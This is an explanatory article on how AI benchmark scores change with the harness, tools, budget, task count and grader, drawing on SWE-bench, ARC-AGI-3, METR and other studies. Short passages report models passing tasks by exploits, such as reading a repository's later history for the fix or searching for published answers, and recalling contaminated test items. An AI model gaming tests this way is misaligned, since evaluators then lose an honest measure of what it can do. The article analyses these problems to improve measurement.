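# How AI benchmark scores rise when the measurement changes

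## What a benchmark score depends on

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for marking the answers. Evaluators run a model on the tasks and usually publish its success rate as a percentage. Readers use that score to compare models or to judge how fast the field is moving. Early benchmarks for language models mostly consisted of questions with short answers. Many current ones are agentic, meaning that the model works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. Those steps need supporting software, and someone has to decide how many to allow. The software and the step limit also affect the score, so it can rise even when the model hasn't changed.

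### One task, from instruction to mark

SWE-bench is a widely used agentic benchmark. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 problems in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem begins with an issue, a user's bug report or feature request. The project's programmers had already resolved every issue and written tests for the fix, so each problem comes with a reference solution and a way to check other solutions.

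One of these tasks is to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this task as a well-made example. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The system under test gets this report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix, but not the tests.

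In a typical run, the harness (the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and stopping rules) sends the model the report with instructions. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for `kernS`, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The model then opens a file, edits it and perhaps retries the failing input. The exchange continues until the model submits its work or the run hits a limit. The harness then collects the edits into a patch, a file that lists the changed lines.

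The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. In the SymPy task, the new test checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression for the input in the bug report. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which catches a patch that fixes the crash but breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 of these tests per task. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test in both groups, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

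Two later versions keep this format. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from the original benchmark that software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a newer, harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, some of them private (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). OpenAI stopped recommending Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken.

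### The score as a function

The SymPy run shows most of the parts that determine a score. Let *m* be the model, *h* the harness, *a* the tool access (what the system may use during the test, such as code execution or the internet) and *b* the budget of tokens, time, machine resources and attempts. For each task *qᵢ* in a set of *n* tasks, the run produces an output *yᵢ*. The grader *g* turns the output into a mark, and a rule *r* combines the marks:

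*yᵢ* = run(*m*, *h*, *a*, *b*, *qᵢ*)

*S* = *r*( *g*(*q₁*, *y₁*), …, *g*(*qₙ*, *yₙ*) )

In SWE-bench, *g* returns 1 or 0 and *r* is the average. A headline such as "model X scores 60%" identifies only *m* and the benchmark, so the reader has to guess the rest.

Even *m* is less definite than it looks, because most evaluators reach a model through a provider's servers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that the provider can alter the result. One provider of the open model GPT-OSS did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting through an intermediary service, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Epoch AI also reports that changing only the harness moved scores on Verified by up to 15 points.

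The budget can matter as much. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort resolved 25.9% of Pro's public tasks with a limit of 50 turns and $2, and the same model resolved 41.8% of the same tasks in their main results. It is a little unclear what changed, because their paper also gives a 50-turn maximum for the main results, while Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists the higher score among runs with 250 turns and no cost limit.

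Scores reported under the same benchmark name can be based on different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI's own *SWE-bench Verified* page uses 484. A system that solves 334 tasks would score 70% out of 477 but 67% out of 500. Neither denominator is dishonest, but a reader comparing the two percentages would see a three-point difference that comes only from the denominator.

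The score also depends on the choice of combining rule. Most SWE-bench results use pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt per task. Under pass@2, a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, pass@1 would be 40% and pass@2 would be 64%, because both attempts would fail 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

Some evaluators combine marks into a quantity other than a percentage. One example is the 50% time horizon, a measure associated with the evaluation organisation METR. It is the estimated length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Evaluators first establish these human times, then fit a curve for the model's chance of success against task length and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an estimated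 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours. It does not measure how long the model itself works. Like other scores, the time horizon depends on the harness, budget and grader, but it also depends on the human timings and the fitted curve.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The practical maximum may be well below 100% because some tasks are flawed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 of the tasks that its o3 model often failed and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, so a system that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. By that estimate, the leading systems had only a few points left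 to gain.

### Model ability and system performance

A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well a given system (a model with its harness, tools and effort setting) performs as people actually use it. Someone asking whether a new training method produced a better model wants to know how able the model is under common conditions, and needs to compare models using the same harness, tools, budget, tasks and grader.

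The SWE-bench website offers two views of its results. The full leaderboard accepts "arbitrary systems", from simple loops to products that generate several solutions and review them. The second view runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain harness that offers only a command line. The maintainers of mini-SWE-agent say they do not tune it to raise scores, but they warn that results from releases 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable because the newer release changed how a model issues commands.

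Leaderboards sometimes rank models that were run with different harnesses. On the Pro leaderboard, Scale Labs marks the top five entries as runs with mini-SWE-agent. The entries below them used another harness, some with the tighter 50-turn limit. Fifth place scored 46.1% and sixth place 45.9%. Scale Labs gives each score a margin of about 3.6 points, which is roughly the variation expected from chance with 731 tasks and does not account for the difference in harness.

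However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others, so the ranking it yields holds only under that harness. They accept both a locked harness and a factorial comparison, which runs several models in several harnesses and reports the result for every pairing. They also argue that, among models of similar ability on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model, but the case for disclosure does not depend on this stronger claim.

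### Dividing a rise between model and harness

The smallest such grid has four cells. The numbers here are invented.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

If a developer replaces both the model and the harness and reports a rise from 40% to 80%, readers can't tell from those two scores how much of the gain came from the model.

Suppose a new model and a new harness together raise a score from 40% to 80%. The credit each gets depends on which change is counted first. If the harness changes first, the old model's score rises to 55%, so the harness accounts for 15 points and the new model for the remaining 25. If the model changes first, the score rises to 50%, so the model accounts for 10 points and the new harness for the remaining 30. Both calculations are correct, but the larger contribution comes from the model in the first and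 the harness in the second.

They disagree because the new harness is worth 15 points to the old model and 30 to the new one. The difference of 15 points is the interaction between model and harness:

80 − 55 − 50 + 40 = 15

One possible cause is that the new harness lets the model run the project's existing tests and revise its patch. A model gains much more from this if it can interpret a failed test. The rise then consists of 10 points from the new model alone, 15 from the new harness alone, and 15 that appear only when the two are combined. Counting the changes one at a time credits the last 15 points to whichever change is counted second. Splitting them evenly gives the model 17.5 points and the harness 22.5, but the even split is a convention that no further measurement would confirm.

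Zhang and colleagues express the same idea through variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean. They divide the variance across a grid into a model part, a harness part and an interaction part. With equal weight on the four invented cells, the harness accounts for 58%, the model for 35% and the interaction for 6%. That 6% represents the same 15 points that determined whether the model or the harness got most of the credit, so a small interaction share of the variance does not guarantee that a division of credit is reliable.

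Published results often include only the old model under the old test conditions and the new model under the new ones, and then no calculation can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the conditions. OpenAI's audit of *SWE-Bench Pro* mentions a rise on the public tasks from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches the best score in an earlier version of the paper's abstract, and the later version of the paper lists 23.3% for GPT-5 at medium effort with limits of 50 turns and $2. The same paper lists 41.8% for GPT-5 with high effort and a looser budget. Measured from that score, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57. Models clearly improved a good deal over those months, but a sizeable part of the headline rise may come from the conditions of the first measurement. OpenAI doesn't give the harness or budget for the 80.3%, so readers can't determine how much.

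### Who or what changed the score

In the invented grid, an evaluator or developer changed the conditions openly. Scores also change for reasons that call for a quite different response, so it helps to identify who or what caused the change.

Evaluators sometimes change the test conditions. Epoch AI says on its Verified page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, and it cautions readers about comparing scores from before and after that date.

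Scores can change when an evaluator repairs or removes faulty tasks. One task in the original SWE-bench concerned a setting in the library scikit-learn that had no effect. The hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the project's programmers had settled in a discussion the system never saw. A sensible fix without that wording would get a false fail, even though it solved the task. When OpenAI and the SWE-bench team screened out such tasks to make SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o's best score with an open-source harness rose from 16% to 33.2%. OpenAI acknowledged that an easier mix of tasks might explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the old score had been too low. Repairs can also lower a score, because better tests would reject incomplete patches that got a false pass when the tests checked too little.

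A model may find an exploit, a way to pass a task without solving it as intended. For example, a code repository keeps a log of its past changes, and if the test environment includes the later history, the log may contain the fix. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes changing the official Pro environment to prevent agents from getting the reference answer this way. A system with internet access may also find a published answer by searching, which is called run-time answer retrieval. The score is the same whether or not the instructions forbade the search.

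Contamination happens earlier, when test questions or answers reach the model during training. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, only the identifier of a Verified task and asked for the task's text and fix. The model reproduced details of both word for word. This can happen without any developer intending it, because the projects behind SWE-bench are public and training data contains a lot of public code. Contamination can also combine with faulty tests. One task required a parameter named `edit_only` that its description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. A more capable model without that memory could easily have failed. Cutting off internet access would stop a model from searching for an answer, but not from recalling one it saw in training.

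A developer games a benchmark when it makes a choice that raises its published score without a matching rise in ability. Clear examples are publishing only the best of many runs and deliberately training on the test answers, which is also contamination.

Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a developer spends a month improving its harness and checks every change against Pro's 731 public tasks. Some changes would help anywhere, such as a reminder to look for other code that calls an edited function. Others might help only with the 11 repositories behind the public tasks, such as a hint about where one project's settings are stored. The developer may not know which changes are of which kind, and may not have meant to mislead anyone. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", which means making small adjustments for as long as the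 score keeps rising.

Deng and colleagues kept 858 tasks from 12 other repositories private to allow later checks for this kind of overfitting. An evaluator can run the old and new harnesses with the same model on both the public and private sets. If the new harness gains 12 points on the public tasks and 7 on the private ones (again invented figures), about 5 of the 12 probably come from tuning to the public set, though chance could also affect the difference. The other 7 are a real improvement in the system, which should matter to a buyer, but they are not evidence that the model got better.

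## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

An evaluator can measure the effect of a harness directly by running one model in two harnesses on the same tasks. Any difference in score beyond chance comes from the harness. The size of that difference varies widely across published experiments. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised one model's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same effort setting. On coding benchmarks, switching between two established harnesses often moves the score by only a point or two.

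### ARC-AGI-3 and discarded reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with a human baseline, so a system that finishes a level can still lose points for unnecessary actions.

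ARC Prize's own harness, which it calls the Standard harness, is deliberately simple. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working text it writes before its visible reply, after each action. On the next turn the model received a record of its past moves with brief notes, but none of the plans or inferences behind them, so it had to interpret the game again. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost its early observations.

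OpenAI changed both features. Retained reasoning keeps the private text in the conversation from one action to the next. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. On the public games, the two settings raised the score of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

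The fall in tokens fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that can see its earlier conclusions needs less reasoning before each move. But the 38.3% came from both settings together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The model's own developer also produced this result, using games that anyone can play online.

ARC Prize conducted an independent test in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It ran the model on its Semi-Private set of games in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much private reasoning a model does.

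| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

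The Provider Adapter harness scored higher than the Standard harness at every effort level and cost less each time. The two harnesses' best scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, come from different effort levels, so the gap between them reflects a change in effort as well as harness. Changing only the harness raised the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Across effort levels, scores spanned 45 points in the Standard harness but varied little in the Provider Adapter harness because they were all close to 100%.

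In the Standard column, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2%) than with it set to "low" (17.5%). ARC Prize offers no explanation. Perhaps, without private reasoning, the model put more of its thinking into the visible notes that the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it may have put the same thinking into private text, which the harness discarded. If this guess is right, the notes should be longer or more informative at "none" than at "low", which could be checked in the model outputs that ARC Prize publishes from its public tests. Chance may also have contributed, and repeated runs at both settings would show how much.

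### Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%

When OpenAI launched Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored earlier. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. TNW had also compared the two scores in its launch coverage.

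The rise of 92.1 points therefore combines the effects of a new model and a new harness. With the Standard harness, changing from Sol to Astra raised the score by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Moving Astra to the Provider Adapter and its best effort level there added the other 37.2. Counting the harness change first might split the rise quite differently, but we can't calculate that split without the grid's missing fourth cell, Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used because it comes from the public set, where Sol also scored higher with the Standard harness (13.3% against 7.8%).

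With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, and it came from the model, assuming that ARC Prize did not alter the harness between the two tests.

### A shared interface or the developer's settings

ARC Prize and OpenAI agree that the harness affects the score but disagree about which harness a benchmark should use. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every provider. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize expects that a future artificial general intelligence would succeed under those conditions. A shared interface also makes it possible to compare models from different companies without crediting one for better supporting software.

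OpenAI argues that an evaluation should use the settings customers use. It trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a test that removes the reasoning puts the model in a situation it was not trained for and that few users will meet. OpenAI says low scores on another public benchmark had earlier turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped reasoning messages.

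OpenAI's case is strong for someone choosing a model to build a product on, because the product can use the same two settings. It is weaker for ranking models across companies, because if each model runs with its own company's memory features, the ranking partly measures those features. A shared harness can still favour some models. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older style of interface that lacked features found in the interface for Claude, Anthropic's model.

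ARC Prize has since decided to publish and label both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes the two conditions side by side. This solves the practical problem for readers, as long as they compare scores with the same label.

### Small differences between coding harnesses

METR tested whether two commercial coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would raise the time horizons it measures. It normally uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. Before each action, Triframe has the model produce advice, then several candidate actions, then ratings of them, and it carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts, and their developers have optimised them for their own models.

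Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples. This leans towards Triframe, but METR does not count the difference as statistically significant.

METR also looked for reasons why the commercial harnesses might have fallen short. It re-scored correct answers that had failed because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Claude Code's results were still improving as it approached its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR ran it again with 32 million, but the estimated time horizon barely changed. Codex may still have been at a disadvantage, because METR ran it with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may suit it better. Codex is also designed for use with a human, and GPT-5 ended many runs by offering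 further help, although no user was present. METR concludes that the commercial harnesses make no huge difference to the time horizon, but it doesn't claim that the harnesses are equal.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) present a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro's public set with 642 tasks. They ran three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in three harnesses. One was the plain mini-SWE-agent, which stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have no such time limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

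| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

Of the six comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only Kimi K3's 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode was statistically significant, and one such result in six could easily be chance. Inkling's difference is clearly real, because it solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi and only 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode.

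Dan and colleagues also divide the variance of the outcomes, each of which is a pass or a fail. The task accounts for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The harness's small share still corresponds to a three-point difference in average score, from 92.2% for Pi to 95.2% for OpenCode. About 94% of runs succeed, so the variance of a single outcome is roughly 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.056. The variance of the three harnesses' average scores is about 0.00016, which is 0.3% of that. Comparing the harness's share with the model's is more useful. By this measure, the choice among the three models mattered about nine times as much as the choice of harness on these tasks.

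High scores also leave little room for a harness to improve results. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved at least 96% of the tasks in their best harness. On the benchmark's 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 in OpenCode and 41 in Pi, while Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi. These gaps are larger in percentage terms than those on the full benchmark, but 51 tasks are too few to measure them well.

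In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found a similar pattern for accuracy, but a much larger effect on token use. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between any two harnesses, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The way runs failed also depended on the harness. With both models, OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while OpenHands-SDK tended to reach its turn limit.

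The choice of harness can therefore greatly change what a buyer pays but barely affect the score, as long as the token budget is generous. Under a tight token limit, the harness that uses more tokens would run out first and be less accurate.

### Reruns and sample size

Vats and Golev ran each combination once, and an eight-point difference on 50 tasks is only four tasks. A model can easily pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To control for this variation, they also reran every model in an unchanged harness.

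A typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Most of the changed outcomes cancel out, because some tasks go from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Liu and Han also checked two of the models for tasks that one harness solved reliably and another didn't, and found no sign of any. When only one harness solved a task in the first run, either harness was about equally likely to do better on it in the second.

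These rates limit what a small comparison can detect. If two runs on 45 tasks disagree on about six tasks, only those six help show which harness is better. Suppose one harness solves all six and the other solves none, a lead of 13 points. If the harnesses were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so even this result would be only just significant. With five such tasks, the chance is above 6%. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five.

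Four of the models were run on a larger set of 447 tasks, of which 445 could be scored. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Ruling out larger differences is better evidence of a small effect than failing to find a significant one.

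Repeating the runs also prevented a false positive. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on this set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that an evaluator with only that run would have reported as a harness effect. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

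Chance can therefore account for many of the small gaps that people report between harnesses. It can't account for the ARC-AGI-3 gap, which was at least 35 points in the same direction at six effort levels. It also can't explain all the differences in Liu and Han's data, where a few model-harness pairings stood out even after reruns.

### Memory limits

Under the Standard harness in ARC-AGI-3, the model could not see something it had already worked out, which may be why replacing the harness raised the score so much. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested part of this idea by changing how much room the model had for its history.

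Lewis compared two configurations of one harness, Yuj. The control showed the model its full conversation and stopped the run when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. The treatment shortened old command outputs once the window was half full, but kept the four newest intact. It also warned the model when it was repeating a failed command and corrected some predictable mistakes in commands. Both configurations used the same copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

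The treatment helped most when the context window was small, as expected if memory explains the harness effect. With a window of 20,480 tokens, it raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. With 43,008 tokens, the number rose from 76 to 87, a difference of borderline significance. With 262,144 tokens, more than almost any run needed, the control solved 102 tasks and the treatment 101. The pattern was the same on 316 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Lewis had selected because they require a lot of reading. The treatment raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a small window, while in a large one the control solved 101 and the treatment 99. The treatment also helped three other models on the Verified tasks in the small window, without any retuning.

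Lewis ran each task once per configuration, so the experiment doesn't show how much results vary between identical runs. Chance is still a poor explanation for the main result, because in the tight window 34 tasks succeeded only with the treatment and 5 only with the control. In the wide window the counts were 9 and 10, as expected if the two configurations were equally good.

The experiment leaves some uncertainty about why the treatment helped. Lewis tested the shortened outputs and the warnings only together, so their effects can't be separated. In the tight window, the treatment ran for 6,517 model turns against the control's 3,280, because the control often stopped when its window filled up. Part of the gain may simply come from being able to continue. The runs at different window sizes took place at different times, so other changes could have affected the results. Still, without the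 memory limit, it is hard to explain why the gain disappeared in a wide window.

To lower a score, a memory limit also has to affect tasks that the model could otherwise solve. mini-SWE-agent has no way to shorten its history, and in one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts ended because the history overflowed the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode lost at most one attempt this way. But they failed most of the same tasks, so the overflow lowered mini-SWE-agent's score only a little.

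None of these coding experiments isolated the effect of losing private reasoning. Liu and Han mention that Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the history, which implies that mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode drop at least some of it, yet Claude Code had no consistent lead over them. The loss may well hurt more in ARC-AGI-3 than in programming, though none of these studies tested this. A coding agent's progress is stored in the files it has edited, which it can reopen. In a game with unknown rules, the early moves mainly give the model an idea of how the game works, and that idea is lost with the reasoning unless the model has written it in its notes.

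### Fit between model and harness

Some large differences between harnesses appear with one model and vanish or reverse with another. OpenCode was the best harness for Inkling in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 comparison. It was the worst for Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's larger task set, 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. But it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks.

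Liu and Han traced the Qwen deficit to a likely cause, the way each harness handles responses that reach its length limit. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, all but one in failure. This weakness in OpenCode would not show up with a model that writes shorter responses. To test the explanation, Liu and Han raised the limit and reran 73 affected tasks twice. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. The increase fits the explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076).

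Training may also fit a model more closely to a particular harness. Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), whose work Liu and Han summarise, found that models trained further on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less. If GPT-5-Codex learned behaviour that works well in Codex, METR's comparison would miss the benefit because it used plain GPT-5.

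*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, also found that the best harness depends on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. To illustrate the importance of the harness, the paper compares two systems whose accuracies were only two points apart but whose costs differed ninefold, at $171 and $1,577. However, the cheaper system was GPT-5 in SeeAct and the more expensive one was Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use. Because both the model and the harness changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from SeeAct.

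In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how models and harnesses interact, and registered the predictions in advance. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts per question. One harness was a plain ReAct loop, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

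Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst harness, at 28 points on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness, but the results contradicted this. Among the Claude models, Opus gained the most from the structured harnesses on the harder questions. The planner-actor-rater design beat ReAct on those questions for the Claude models but not for the OpenAI and Google models.

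The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect that hit the structured harnesses hardest. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser, while the two structured harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's gap is between ReAct and the structured harnesses, so some of it may come from the difference in tools. Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off, which is not how most people would use them for hard questions. A written plan might add less to a model that already reasons before it acts. Finally, chance alone will nearly always produce some gap between the best and worst of three harnesses, even if all three are equally good. The test for an interaction between model and harness is better evidence than the largest gap, and it was significant in every version of the analysis.

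### Tuning, connections and work done by the harness

A harness can also score well because its developers built it for the test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared harnesses built for one benchmark with a generalist harness. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was usually cheaper, but Kapoor and colleagues call its loss of accuracy substantial.

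The specialised harnesses contain prompts and tools for a known type of task. Some of these should help with any task of that type, and some might help only with the benchmark. Telling them apart requires new tasks, which this comparison did not include. Lewis's treatment has a milder form of the same problem, because its settings were developed during earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks. It also worked with three other models, so the settings were not specific to one model, but all of those models attempted the same 169 tasks.

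The Decoder reports that in work with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. We would expect this gap if the harness were tuned to the known environment, but a fair estimate of the effect would need more environments and the same model's score on each in a plain harness. Retained reasoning and compaction differ because neither contains anything about particular games, and Astra's gain appeared on the Semi-Private set.

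Poor engineering can also look like a harness effect. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) compared five harnesses on coding tasks with one fixed model and found that scores differed by up to 27.4 points. But as Liu and Han note, one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with the full one. A poor adapter can thus lower a score by more than any difference in design between the harnesses. Dan and colleagues had a smaller problem of this kind, in which 13 attempts failed because Pi and OpenCode placed a different copy of the program Node on the agent's path from the one the grader used. Reading the transcripts of unexpected failures, as METR did, is the obvious way to catch such errors.

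A harness can do the work that the benchmark is supposed to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a benchmark where the system downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, cleaned the records and submitted them itself. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also checked the form of the submission and not the records, but even a correct grader gave every model the same score with the original harness. When the team left the decisions to the models and also graded the records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

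The most direct way to tune a harness is to put test questions in it. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used a harness from the official code of TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The harness gave the model worked examples before each task, and some of these examples were tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only when they analysed the logs after paying for the runs, and they removed the harness from their results.

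## Experiments that change tools, internet access and budgets

Two evaluators can run the same model in the same harness and get different scores if one allows web search, a longer run or a larger machine. Some of these changes barely affect the score, while others have more than doubled it.

### Scores with and without tools

A tool can raise a score by doing part of the task, letting the system check its work, or retrieving the published answer. Whether the higher score still measures the intended ability depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

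Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives three models' scores with and without tools on Chartography, a benchmark of 100 questions about specialised charts. With tools, the models could do part of the task by cropping the image and writing programs to analyse it.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |
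| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 |

Someone studying how well models read images should use the scores without tools, because a tool that measures the position of a line does some of the reading for the model. A company that needs numbers from charts should use the scores with tools, since it can give the model the same tools. The choice also affects the gap between models. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by 3.2 with them.

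Tools made much less difference on ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems taken from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Anthropic ran each problem four times, so the gap is 5 of 196 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, a gap of one attempt. Both models already scored over 90% without tools, which left little room for improvement.

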